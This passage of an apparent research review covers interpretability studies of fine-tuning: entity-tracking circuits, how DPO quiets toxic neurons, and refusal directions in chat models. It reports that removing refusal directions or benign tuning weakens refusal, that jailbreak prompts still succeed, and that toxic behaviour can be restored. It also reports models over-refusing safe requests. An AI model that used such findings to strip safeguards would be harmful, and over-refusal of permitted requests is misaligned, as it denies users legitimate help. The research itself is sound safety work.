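A layer can be essential to a tuned model's decision and yet hardly change during fine-tuning, because pretraining had already taught it what it needed to do. In the Python refusal, for example, the last layers might change a great deal as they learn to favour an apology, while the layers that recognise "kill" stay almost the same. Someone who looked for the cause only in the layers that changed most would find the apology and miss the feature that triggers it.

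Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fully fine-tuned four models, of up to seven billion parameters, to classify sentiment, answer questions or translate. To estimate how much each connection inside a tuned model affected the output, they masked the important words in an input, recorded how the signal along each connection changed, and multiplied that change by the output's sensitivity to the signal. They then checked the estimates by patching signals from the masked input into the connections identified as important. Performance fell much more than when they did the same to randomly chosen connections.

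The most important connections were concentrated in a few layers, which were often not the layers whose attention patterns had changed most. Li and colleagues describe the relationship between change and importance as weak. We would expect this if the tuned models relied partly on components formed during pretraining, but the result does not prove that they did.

The layers that change most may not be the best ones to train. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that the final layers of instruction-tuned models differed most from those of their base models. But OLMo2-7B scored 37.5% on school maths problems when LoRA was applied to only one fifth of its layers, away from both ends, and 28% when LoRA was spread across all the layers with about the same number of trainable weights. In the smallest OLMo2 model, training only the last fifth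 gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. Billa's similar experiment had mixed results. Placing LoRA in the layers that changed most usually beat random placement in Mamba, which is not a transformer, but in BERT it did so for only one of three objectives.

Summarising the profile as a slope can also hide where the change is largest. When Billa trained the small Pythia model with SimCSE, the distance was 0.13 at 10% of the network's depth, 1.18 at 40%, and only 0.57 at the final layer. The slope was still 0.42, the steepest for that model under any of the four objectives.

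Repeating a measurement of which layer changed most can show that the result is stable, but not that the layer caused the shift in behaviour. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), which proposes standards for explaining such shifts, includes an example in which the third-to-last layer changed most. The result was almost identical with paraphrased prompts and with different random seeds in training, but the paper still labels it correlational and treats the layer as a candidate to investigate.

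### Patching a tuned model into its base model

An earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), used interventions to compare a base model with its tuned versions on entity tracking, the ability to remember which property belongs to which thing. Each prompt listed seven boxes and the object in each, followed by a question about what one of the boxes contained.

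One study of entity tracking compared Llama-7B, a base model, with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna was fine-tuned on users' conversations with a chatbot. Goat and FLoat were trained on the same arithmetic data, Goat with LoRA and FLoat with full fine-tuning. The arithmetic training improved entity tracking, although the data contained none of the boxes used in the tracking task.

In Llama-7B, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. When they replaced the outputs of all the other heads with average values, the circuit alone matched the whole model's accuracy. They then kept the same 72 heads in each tuned model.

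| Model | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat (LoRA) | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat (all weights) | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. In this case, the old circuit remained useful whether the arithmetic training updated every weight or only a low-rank addition.

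To find out what the heads did, Prakash and colleagues copied activations between prompts. In one test, the first prompt asked about the third box in its list, and the second asked about the first box in its own list. When they copied certain heads' outputs from the first prompt into the second, the model tended to name the third object in the second prompt's list. Those heads carried a position in the list, and other heads then used that position to fetch the object. The same groups of heads had the same roles in all four models.

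The researchers also used what they call cross-model activation patching. They gave Llama and a tuned model the same prompt and replaced the outputs of selected heads in Llama with those from the tuned model. Patching the heads that fetch the object raised Llama's accuracy to the level of Goat or FLoat, and patching the heads that pass along the position also helped considerably. Llama's later layers could evidently use the tuned activations, so fine-tuning had not made the format of this information incompatible with the base model.

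Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had enhanced an existing mechanism. The patching supports this better than a comparison of layers could, but it does not show that the object-fetching heads themselves improved. Their outputs depend on everything earlier in the tuned model, so copying those outputs also carries over the effects of any earlier improvements.

The circuits were also larger after fine-tuning. Searching Goat and FLoat from scratch, the researchers found circuits of 175 heads in each. They describe these as roughly containing the original circuit, but only 27 of Llama's 40 object-fetching heads reappeared in the same role in Goat. Some of the extra heads may already have been useful before tuning. With only Goat's 175 heads active, Llama scored 77%, above its usual 66%. The researchers suspect that some of the heads they had switched off were pushing the model away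 from the right answer. If so, part of the improvement after arithmetic training could have come from weakening this interference.

Later work complicates the picture further. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes that models find an object through the name of its box or a pointer to the object itself, as well as by position. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly changed the connections in their maths circuits. If the same is true here, the same heads could remain while the connections between them change. Prakash and colleagues studied one task and three tuned models, and they said that more cases would be needed to show whether their result was typical.

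Reusing a component can also hurt performance on other tasks. Arithmetic training improved entity tracking, but when Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on one task, performance on a very different task usually fell. It fell further when the two tasks shared more components. Freezing the shared components during training reduced the drop, which suggests that fine-tuning had adapted them to the new task at the expense of the old one.

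## Preference training that made GPT-2 less toxic

Most of the tuned models discussed so far learned by imitation, whereas preference training also shows a model what to avoid. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, an early study, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested whether this removes whatever produced the bad answers. They used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model released by OpenAI in 2019, less likely to swear and insult people. They concluded that the parts of the network that promote toxic language remained, and that the model had learned to avoid triggering them. A later study of four models found that this avoidance explains at most about a quarter of the training's effect.

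### Key and value vectors

Each of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers has an attention part and a feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each MLP contains 4,096 neurons. A neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v, and the MLP's output is the sum

MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = g(kᵢ · x).

Here x is the residual stream and g is GeLU, a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into negative values close to zero. The key determines how strongly the neuron responds to x, and the neuron then adds its value vector, scaled by m, to the residual stream. If u is the output vector for some word, the word's score is the dot product of u with the final residual stream, so adding mv changes the score by u · mv. The model exponentiates the scores and rescales the results to get probabilities that sum to 1, so adding mv multiplies the word's probability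 by exp(u · mv) before rescaling. A value vector that points toward the output vectors of insults therefore makes insults more likely whenever m is positive.

To find such neurons, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last layer's activations for about 560,000 online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe was right 94% of the time. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe and called them toxic vectors. One in layer 18 promotes "idiots", "stupid" and "smug", and one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".

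Subtracting one toxic vector from the last layer's activations lowered GPT-2's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text. The score is an automated estimate of how likely readers are to find a text toxic. The drop shows that the vector affects the output, but not how much of GPT-2's toxic language came from the vector's neuron, because the researchers subtracted the vector whether or not the neuron was active.

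### What DPO optimises

Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences for training. The preferred continuation in each pair was GPT-2's own. They produced the rejected one by pushing GPT-2's activations toward text that the toxicity probe would classify as toxic. DPO's loss falls as the preferred continuation becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. If the ratio of their probabilities is R times what it was under the frozen starting model, the loss is −log σ(β log R), where σ is the logistic function.

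Before training, R is 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the polite continuation and cuts the probability of the toxic one to a tenth of what it was. R is then 20, and with β = 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues used, the loss falls to about 0.55. The loss depends only on the probabilities of whole continuations, so any internal change that produced the same probabilities would give the same loss.

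### What changed inside GPT-2

Training on roughly 6,700 pairs cut the toxicity score by more than half, to 0.208. The weights barely changed, and every parameter matrix had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The toxic vectors were also practically unchanged, but the neurons they belonged to were less active on the same prompts.

Lee and colleagues explain this drop geometrically. A neuron's key defines a region of activation space,

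γ(k) = { x : g(k · x) > 0 },

in which the neuron is active. They compared the residual stream before and after DPO on the same prompts, and found that it had shifted in a consistent direction, out of the regions that trigger toxic vectors. They call this shift an offset. It came from small changes spread over many value vectors in earlier layers.

Most of those value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the offset, but they still contributed to it. This is because GeLU gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation, and most neurons are inactive on any given prompt. If a value vector changes by δv and its neuron has activation m, the residual stream changes by about m · δv. When m is negative, this change points opposite to δv and so adds to the offset.

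### How tiny changes add up

About 78,000 MLP neurons come before layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic vectors. If each neuron shifted the residual stream by one unit in a random direction, the total shift would be about 280 units, the square root of 78,000. If they all shifted it in the same direction, the total would be 78,000 units. Real changes lie in between, but consistent shifts from many neurons can add up to a large one even when no single weight has changed much.

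The shift can then disproportionately affect a neuron near its threshold. If k · x falls from 0.5 to −0.5, GeLU's output falls from 0.35 to −0.15, and the neuron goes from promoting an insult to slightly suppressing it.

A small change in the scores can alter which word the model ranks first. Given "You are such a piece of", the original GPT-2 ranked an expletive first and "work" second. After DPO, "work" ranked first and the expletive third. The tuned model continued, "I have been a fan of your work". The expletive was still likely, but once the model had written "work", that word shaped the rest of the sentence.

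These small, widespread changes differ from the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found, which were confined to a few neurons or layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that a penalty for drifting from the starting model encourages small changes everywhere, while ordinary fine-tuning, which has no such penalty, can make large local changes. DPO's comparison with the frozen starting model has a similar role to this penalty. Lee and colleagues did not test their explanation, and their very low learning rate of 0.000001 could also explain why the weights changed so little. One way to test it would be to train the same model with ORPO, which has no frozen copy.

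The published version of the study adds Llama-2-7B, where the toxic vectors also remained after DPO. In Llama's MLPs, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms, one of them a gate. DPO reduced both terms for the toxic neurons, but the researchers did not see the shift in earlier value vectors found in GPT-2. That shift may therefore be specific to GPT-2's architecture. Lee and colleagues also showed that they could restore the toxic behaviour in both models.

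### Measuring the toxic neurons' share

Lee and colleagues had shown that the toxic neurons became less active and that the model became less toxic, but not that the drop in activity caused most of the drop in toxicity. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly. Andrew Lee, who led the earlier study, is a co-author.

They trained GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B with DPO on the same pairs of continuations and tested them on the same 1,199 prompts. They then set selected neurons in each base model to their average post-DPO activations. If lower activation of toxic neurons explained the drop in toxicity, patching those neurons alone should have brought the base model's toxicity close to the tuned model's.

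They first patched the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the toxicity probe, twice as many as Lee and colleagues had used. This produced 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 and only 2% in Gemma. When they chose only neurons that clearly promoted toxic words, the share was 20% in GPT-2 and 2% or less in the other three models.

The remaining effect came from neurons that have no obvious connection with toxic language. Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron added along the probe's direction W, and how far that amount fell during DPO:

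Δᵢ = (mᵢvᵢ before DPO − mᵢvᵢ after DPO) · W/‖W‖.

After DPO, the contribution to toxicity fell for 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons, depending on the model, and rose for the rest. The researchers sorted the neurons whose contribution fell into four groups, according to whether the value vector pointed toward or away from toxicity and whether the activation before DPO was positive or negative. They then patched one group after another into the base model. The table shows the resulting scores as shares of DPO's total reduction in toxicity.

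| Neurons patched | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1 | Gemma-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 most toxic neurons | 24% | 3% | 2% | 16% |
| Toward toxicity, positive activation | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Also away from toxicity, negative activation | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| Also toward toxicity, negative activation | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| All four groups | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

(Yang and colleagues give two slightly different DPO scores for Mistral. The table uses the lower one.)

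The effect of patching a group can depend on which neurons the researchers have already patched, so the increases from row to row are not independent shares. The effects can also be irregular. In Mistral, the 256 most toxic neurons gave 16% of the reduction, but the first group, with about 70,000 neurons, gave only 2%. The results also depend on the measure. *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an earlier version of the work, measured changes along the probe's direction and attributed 31.8% of the reduction to toxic neurons.

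### How much the four groups explain

The patching is good evidence that the toxic neurons are not enough. The evidence that the four groups form the actual mechanism is weaker.

Yang and colleagues report that in these groups, neurons aligned with toxicity became less active and neurons aligned against it became more active. This follows almost directly from how they chose the groups. The value vectors hardly changed, so Δᵢ is roughly the fall in a neuron's activation multiplied by its alignment with W. If Δᵢ is positive, activation must have fallen in a neuron aligned with toxicity and risen in one aligned against it. The groups also leave out every neuron whose change pushed toward toxicity, which probably explains how patching the groups could reduce toxicity by more than DPO did.

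Across all neurons, the change in activation had almost no correlation with alignment to the probe (0.004 or less in every model), and Yang and colleagues describe the changes as largely random. On this view, DPO made many small changes that nearly cancelled out, leaving a modest net shift toward less toxicity.

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer pattern with the same training pairs. DPO changed activations most in the neurons whose value vectors pointed most strongly toward or away from toxicity. The two results are compatible because Sepahvand and colleagues measured the size of each change, not its sign. Large changes at both extremes can still give a correlation near zero if some are increases and others are decreases.

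In another experiment, Yang and colleagues edited the base models' activations directly instead of using DPO. They changed 55% of the neurons by 1% each, always in the direction that should reduce toxicity. GPT-2's toxicity score fell from 0.545 to 0.203, slightly below the 0.210 that DPO achieved. (They used a different toxicity classifier from Lee and colleagues, so the two studies' scores are not comparable.) The experiment shows that tiny changes can add up to a large effect when they are coordinated, but DPO's changes were much less coordinated, so it does not show that DPO works this way.

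### Two explanations of the same change

Both studies found that small weight changes, spread across the network, changed the model's behaviour a great deal. They explain differently how those changes reduced toxicity. In the first account, the changes make a small set of toxic neurons less active. In the second, most of the reduction comes from thousands of other neurons that each add slightly less toxicity to the residual stream, and the lower activity of the toxic neurons accounts for only a small part.

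Neither comparing weights nor observing that the toxic neurons became less active can settle this, since both accounts predict the drop in activity. The difference matters in practice if a developer monitors only the toxic neurons to check whether safety training still holds. That check is sensible under the first account but would miss most of the mechanism under the second.

Yang and colleagues' patch shows that quieting the toxic neurons is not sufficient to reproduce DPO's effect in a base model, but not how much the tuned model depends on their being quiet. The neurons' effect could differ between the two models because it depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Patching in the opposite direction, by giving the tuned model the base model's activations for the toxic neurons only, would distinguish the two accounts. If toxicity returned to nearly its old level, the first account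 would be largely right about the tuned model, and if it hardly changed, the second would be.

Yang and colleagues do not report this test, and no later study seems to have run it. The closest is probably *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025), which patched activations between Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version and found the largest effects in the middle layers. But it replaced whole layers, used only 80 pairs of responses about general helpfulness and harmlessness, and did not examine toxic neurons.

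Other work has concentrated on the offset. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO in general acts like a steering vector added to a model's activations. For a single choice between two next tokens a and b, the reasoning is simple. With final activation h and output vectors u,

log P(a) − log P(b) = (uₐ − u_b) · h,

so moving h along uₐ − u_b favours a. However, *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that this direction depends on the two tokens, so the formula alone does not imply one direction for all examples. A shared direction is more plausible for toxicity than for preferences in general, because the rejected continuations use similar words. Even if there is one, it would not reveal whether the offset works mainly by quieting toxic neurons.

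The reverse patch would also need a better way to identify toxic neurons. Both studies used one probe, trained on the last layer, to classify neurons throughout the network. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) trained separate probes at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B and found that most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The last layer's probe could therefore classify an early neuron as neutral even if that neuron promotes toxicity through later layers. If many neurons do this, the toxic neurons' true share could be larger than the 3% that Yang and colleagues measured in that model.

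## Refusal before and after safety training

Lee and colleagues used DPO to suppress a behavior in GPT-2, whereas safety training mostly aims to add one, refusal, because base models go along with many requests that a chat model should decline. Tuning could build refusal from scratch or connect an apology to something the model learned in pretraining. Most research on which of these happens starts from a single vector.

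Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each one they found a direction in the residual stream that controlled whether the model refused. This refusal direction is the difference between two averages:

r = (1/|H|) Σ_{x∈H} h(x) − (1/|S|) Σ_{x∈S} h(x).

H is a set of harmful requests, S is a set of harmless ones, and h(x) is the model's activation at a chosen layer and token for input x. Each choice of layer and token gives a different r, so researchers compute many candidates and keep the one that affects refusal most.

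The formula compares harmful requests with harmless ones, not refusals with answers. A tuned model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so r mixes whatever the model uses to recognise harm with whatever it uses to refuse. A base model refuses much less often, so its r may mostly reflect how it recognises harm, or just the difference in topic.

In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues looked for the chat models' refusal directions in the corresponding base models. The base models already expressed these directions on harmful prompts, which suggests that safety training didn't create them from scratch. But this result, like a probe's, only shows that the directions were present, so the base models may not have used them for anything.

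### Moving directions between models

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite transfer. They computed a refusal direction from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and added it to two tuned versions while those versions answered 100 harmless requests. One had gone through supervised fine-tuning only, and the other, Meta's Instruct model, had gone through every stage of post-training. The table shows how often each model opened its reply with a phrase such as "I can't".

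| Direction added | Base model | Supervised version | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Base model's | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| Supervised version's | not reported | 100% | 98% |
| Instruct's | not reported | not reported | 100% |

The base model's refusal direction had very little effect on Instruct. Removing it also barely changed how often the tuned models refused harmful requests, whereas removing Instruct's own direction nearly eliminated Instruct's refusals. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, and they reached the same conclusion for a small Qwen model and Gemma-2-9B.

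They also computed a direction for whether a statement is true, and the base model's version flipped Instruct's true-or-false answers about as well as Instruct's own did. Their method can therefore detect a direction that survives tuning, so the poor transfer seems specific to refusal.

The base model's direction made the supervised version refuse 85% of harmless requests, although its cosine similarity with that version's own direction was very low. A direction can evidently cause refusal without resembling the one the formula produces. Instruct responded much less, but it is hard to say why, because the two tuned versions come from different developers and were trained on different data. The base direction was also weak in the base model itself, where removing it lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%. It may have partly failed in Instruct because it was a poor refusal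 direction from the start.

These results need not contradict those of Arditi and colleagues, because the two studies transferred different vectors between models. Arditi and colleagues measured the base model's activations along the tuned model's direction, while Du and colleagues used the base model's direction in the tuned model. Suppose that in the base model, harmful and harmless prompts differ by 1 unit along the tuned direction and by 5 units at right angles to it. If activations otherwise vary little along the tuned direction, 1 unit is enough to tell the prompts apart. But the base model's own direction has a cosine similarity of only 1/√26, or about 0.2, with the tuned direction. Adding it to the tuned model therefore moves activations only about a fifth as far along the tuned direction as adding a tuned vector of the same length. Removing it from an activation that lies along the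 tuned direction leaves about 96% of the activation's component in that direction.

Transfer from tuned to base models works better. Du and colleagues report that a tuned model's direction steers its base model, as earlier work found. So some base models must already have a path from this direction to a refusal, even if they seldom use it. This is stronger evidence that pretraining supplied part of the mechanism than the reading alone.

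### Old features with new triggers

A tuned direction that differs from the base model's could still be made up of features the base model already had. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained sparse autoencoders with 65,536 features each on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. The autoencoders reconstructed the chat models' activations only about 7% to 9% less well than the base models'. But on tokens where the two models' activations differed substantially, the sets of active features overlapped by only 10% to 50%. The researchers call this feature drift, meaning that a feature keeps its direction but tuning changes which inputs activate it.

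One study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B ranked features separately in the base and chat models by how much more active each was on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Only 5 of the top 64 were the same in both models. The study then combined each set of 64 into the closest possible approximation of the chat model's refusal direction and tested both approximations in the chat model.

The 64 features chosen from the chat model's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction. Adding their combination made the model refuse about half of all harmless requests, and removing it weakened refusal of harmful requests about as much as removing the refusal direction itself. The features chosen from the base model's activations had a similarity of 0.34. Adding their combination caused refusal less than 5% of the time, and removing it had a much smaller effect.

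The chat model refuses partly through directions that already existed in the base model, but most of these directions do not activate on harmful prompts in the base model. A researcher who labelled them from the texts that activate them in the base model would probably give them labels unrelated to harm, which would be accurate for that model but misleading for the chat model.

A cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 features account for about 26% of the refusal direction's squared length (0.51²). Sixty-four random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space would account for about 3%, so the match is well above chance but leaves about three quarters unexplained. An autoencoder trained on the base model also can't reveal features that are new after safety training, because it describes every activation with old features and leaves whatever they can't express as reconstruction error.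 Crosscoders, which are trained on both models together, can represent new refusal features, but old features sometimes appear new in them.

### Recognising harm and refusing

In most data, tuned models refuse the harmful requests and accept the harmless ones, so harm and refusal are hard to separate. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated them in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by using chat models' mistakes. They collected harmful requests that the models had accepted and harmless ones that the models had refused, and compared these with correctly handled requests of both kinds.

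They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed markers that follow the request and start the assistant's turn. At the end of the request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, so a harmless request that the model refused was closer to other harmless requests. At the end of the template, activations clustered by whether the model refused, so the same request was closer to the harmful requests it refused.

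Zhao and colleagues point out that this clustering could also arise if the model reassesses the request between the two tokens and wrongly decides that it is harmful. To rule this out, they computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so they needed a task on which the two would have different effects. They appended a question to each request asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model should reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

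For harmless requests, the models normally replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The first result is more convincing because a direction that only made the model decline requests would not produce "Certainly". The second is harder to interpret because refusals also often begin with "No", so the refusal direction could have favoured that word even if it had also raised the model's estimate of harm.

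Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, used the same two tokens to study how refusal weakens. Further tuning on ordinary, harmless data can make a chat model less likely to refuse. Cao and colleagues trained probes for harmfulness on eight chat models, froze them, and applied them to 138 further-tuned versions. For each probe, they computed

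d′ = (mean score on harmful requests − mean score on harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation

and divided the tuned model's d′ by the original's. A ratio of 1 means that the old probe separates the two kinds of request as well as it did before.

The ratio at the end of the request stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, where the model computes the first token of its reply, the median ratio was 0.87 in models that still refused about as often as before and 0.38 in models whose refusals had weakened. The ratio was lower in models whose harmful compliance had risen more (rank correlation of −0.87). This held for both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

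Some change at the end of the template is normal, because any tuning on responses affects how they begin. Cao and colleagues checked this with a probe for the length of the request. The probe's ratio at that token also fell, to 0.72 where refusal survived and 0.58 where it weakened, but the ratio followed refusal much less closely. The models could still represent harm even though they refused less often, but a researcher who read only the end of the template might wrongly conclude that they were losing this ability.

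Other models show a similar separation, with exceptions. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that in a multilingual model, harm becomes readable in the middle layers, while the change that accompanies refusal keeps growing into the late layers. The directions for harm and refusal were nearly perpendicular at every layer, with cosine similarities of 0.10 or less. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.16 in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open reasoning model. But only two of the four models in that study based refusal on harm specifically, and the evidence for GPT-OSS was correlational. A third model responded to moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was unclear.

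A high reading on the refusal direction suggests that a model is about to refuse, but not why. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared requests that models refuse because they are unsafe with requests that they refuse because they lack the knowledge to answer. It used 213 sets of matched prompts, in which each refused prompt had a close counterpart that the models answered. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. Signals specific to one kind became prominent mainly in the upper layers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies several distinct refusal directions, which produce refusals in different styles.

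Arditi and colleagues may therefore have detected the base models' recognition of harm, which tuning later connected more firmly to refusal. That would also explain why the base model's own direction steers Instruct so poorly. But the evidence is indirect, because Zhao and colleagues studied only instruction-tuned models and Cao and colleagues started from models that had already had safety training.

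### Three training methods on three base models

If tuning mainly builds the connection between harm and refusal, different kinds of tuning might build it differently. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested this by training the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. One was ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The second was SFT on responses that first reason about whether the request is safe. The third was ORPO, which adds a preference term to the supervised loss:

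L = L_SFT − β log σ( log [odds(y⁺|x) / odds(y⁻|x)] ), where odds(y|x) = P(y|x) / (1 − P(y|x)).

The loss falls as the odds of the preferred response y⁺ rise relative to those of the rejected one. β sets the weight of this term and is 0.1 in these experiments.

The researchers measured harmful compliance on 420 StrongREJECT prompts, which make harmful requests either directly or in one of six disguises. They counted the responses that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labelled harmful. They measured false refusals on XSTest's safe prompts by searching the responses for typical refusal phrases.

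| Training | Llama: harmful compliance | Llama: false refusals | Gemma: harmful compliance | Gemma: false refusals | Qwen: harmful compliance | Qwen: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% | 6.0% | 72.1% | 0.4% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| SFT | 34.3% | 59.6% | 31.0% | 36.0% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% | 7.9% | 0.8% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

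Ordinary SFT did worst of the three methods on both measures in every model. The Llama version still complied with a third of the harmful requests and refused well over half of the safe ones, so it was not simply more cautious. Kim and Kim had seen similar over-refusal after training the same base model on stock apologies. The benefit of reasoning also fits Si and colleagues' finding that adding a short reflection to the training data led the model to answer the Python question.

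The ORPO figures are harder to compare with the others because the training data differed. Both SFT versions were trained on 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of responses, so Nguyen and colleagues built a different set of 11,179 prompts from the safety data, apparently without the ordinary instructions. ORPO's low harmful compliance could therefore come from training on nearly three times as many safety examples. One would expect such a mix to produce more false refusals, but ORPO produced fewer than SFT in all three models.

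The advantage of reasoning also depends on the test. On 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, another collection of disguised harmful requests, the Llama version trained with reasoning complied with 45.3%, hardly better than the 47.8% for ordinary SFT. The compliance rate for ORPO was 21.8%.

#### Diverging directions

Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction at every layer from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, each training method moved the direction away from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions after SFT and ORPO remained closer to each other than to the direction after reasoning.

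Differences in the training prompts can't easily explain this pattern. The two SFT versions used the same prompts, yet the one without reasoning ended up closer to ORPO, which used a different mix. The reasoning version differs in the text it learned to write before its answer, which could also affect the measurement. If a model is about to start reasoning at the end of the prompt, whether it will refuse may not be determined yet, and that alone would make its activations there differ. This is plausible for Gemma and Qwen, which wrote out their reasoning before answering both harmful and harmless prompts. It is less plausible for Llama, which often refused direct harmful requests without visible reasoning in the examples shown.

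The degree to which the directions reconverged varied by model. In Gemma, all three directions partly reconverged in layers 13 to 21 of 42, and the similarity between SFT and ORPO then fell only from 0.8 to 0.72. In Qwen, the SFT and ORPO directions reconverged in the middle layers, but the reasoning version's direction did not. The directions reconverged least in Llama.

Relative to the average size of the activations, the direction in Llama and Qwen was strongest between layers 22 and 30 after SFT and ORPO, but after reasoning training it strengthened gradually through the network. In Gemma, the ORPO version instead had an unusually strong direction in the late layers.

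#### Heads and MLP layers

To find out which components mattered, the researchers copied activations from the run on a harmless prompt into the run on its harmful counterpart. They measured

Δ = (D_patched − D_harmful) / (D_harmless − D_harmful),

where D is the difference between the scores of the likeliest refusal token and the likeliest compliance token. If Δ is 1, the patch makes the model respond as it would to the harmless prompt, and if Δ is 0, the patch has no effect. A positive value for a component means that it was supporting refusal, and a negative one means that it was working against it. Nguyen and colleagues patched whole layers first, then used a faster gradient-based estimate to choose components in the five most important layers, and patched those individually.

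| Model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Attention head 25 in layer 30 has the largest effect, against refusal (−0.33) | The MLP in layer 31 strongly supports refusal (+0.90) | Effects spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma | Heads and MLPs all support refusal to a similar degree (between +0.24 and +0.47) | The MLP in layer 39 works against refusal (−0.44), the one in layer 37 supports it (+0.25), and heads matter little | Same pattern as SFT |
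| Qwen | MLPs in the top layers support refusal | The MLP in layer 31 works against refusal (−0.36) | The MLP in layer 32 supports refusal (+0.48), as does head 11 in layer 31, more weakly (+0.19) |

In Llama, head 25 worked against refusal under all three methods, though less after reasoning (−0.20) and ORPO (−0.15) training. The three versions probably inherited this from their common base model, since separate training runs are unlikely to have given the same head the same role by coincidence. Patching the base model would show whether the head had this effect before tuning, but the published results cover only the tuned versions.

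That gap also weakens one of Nguyen and colleagues' conclusions. In every tuned model except the Gemma version trained with reasoning, patching the first layer had a positive effect, which they take as a sign that pretraining had already embedded concepts of harm. But the prompts contain different words, and an effect in the first layer may reflect only that difference. It is therefore weak evidence of when the model learned what the words mean.

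Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO's changes were so widespread because of its penalty for drifting. ORPO has no such penalty, but the effects in the ORPO version of Llama were also diffuse, which counts slightly against their idea. However, a component's importance for refusal is not the same as how much training changed it.

The component rankings are stable for some models but not for others. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the new rankings correlated with the original at 0.93 for the reasoning version of Gemma, but at only 0.45 and 0.39 for its SFT and ORPO versions, whose components had similar effects. They also appear to have trained one model for each combination, so chance differences between training runs, which resampling prompts doesn't measure, could account for some of the contrasts in the table.

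#### Steering toward refusal

The researchers then added each model's refusal direction to make it refuse more often. In Gemma and Qwen, they compared steering at the five layers where the direction was strongest with steering at the five where patching had the largest effect on refusal. For the Gemma version trained with reasoning, steering worked better at the layers where the direction was strongest, lowering compliance on a sample of WildJailbreak prompts from 36.0% to 17.2%. Steering at the layers where patching had the largest effect lowered it only from 38.0% to 32.8%.

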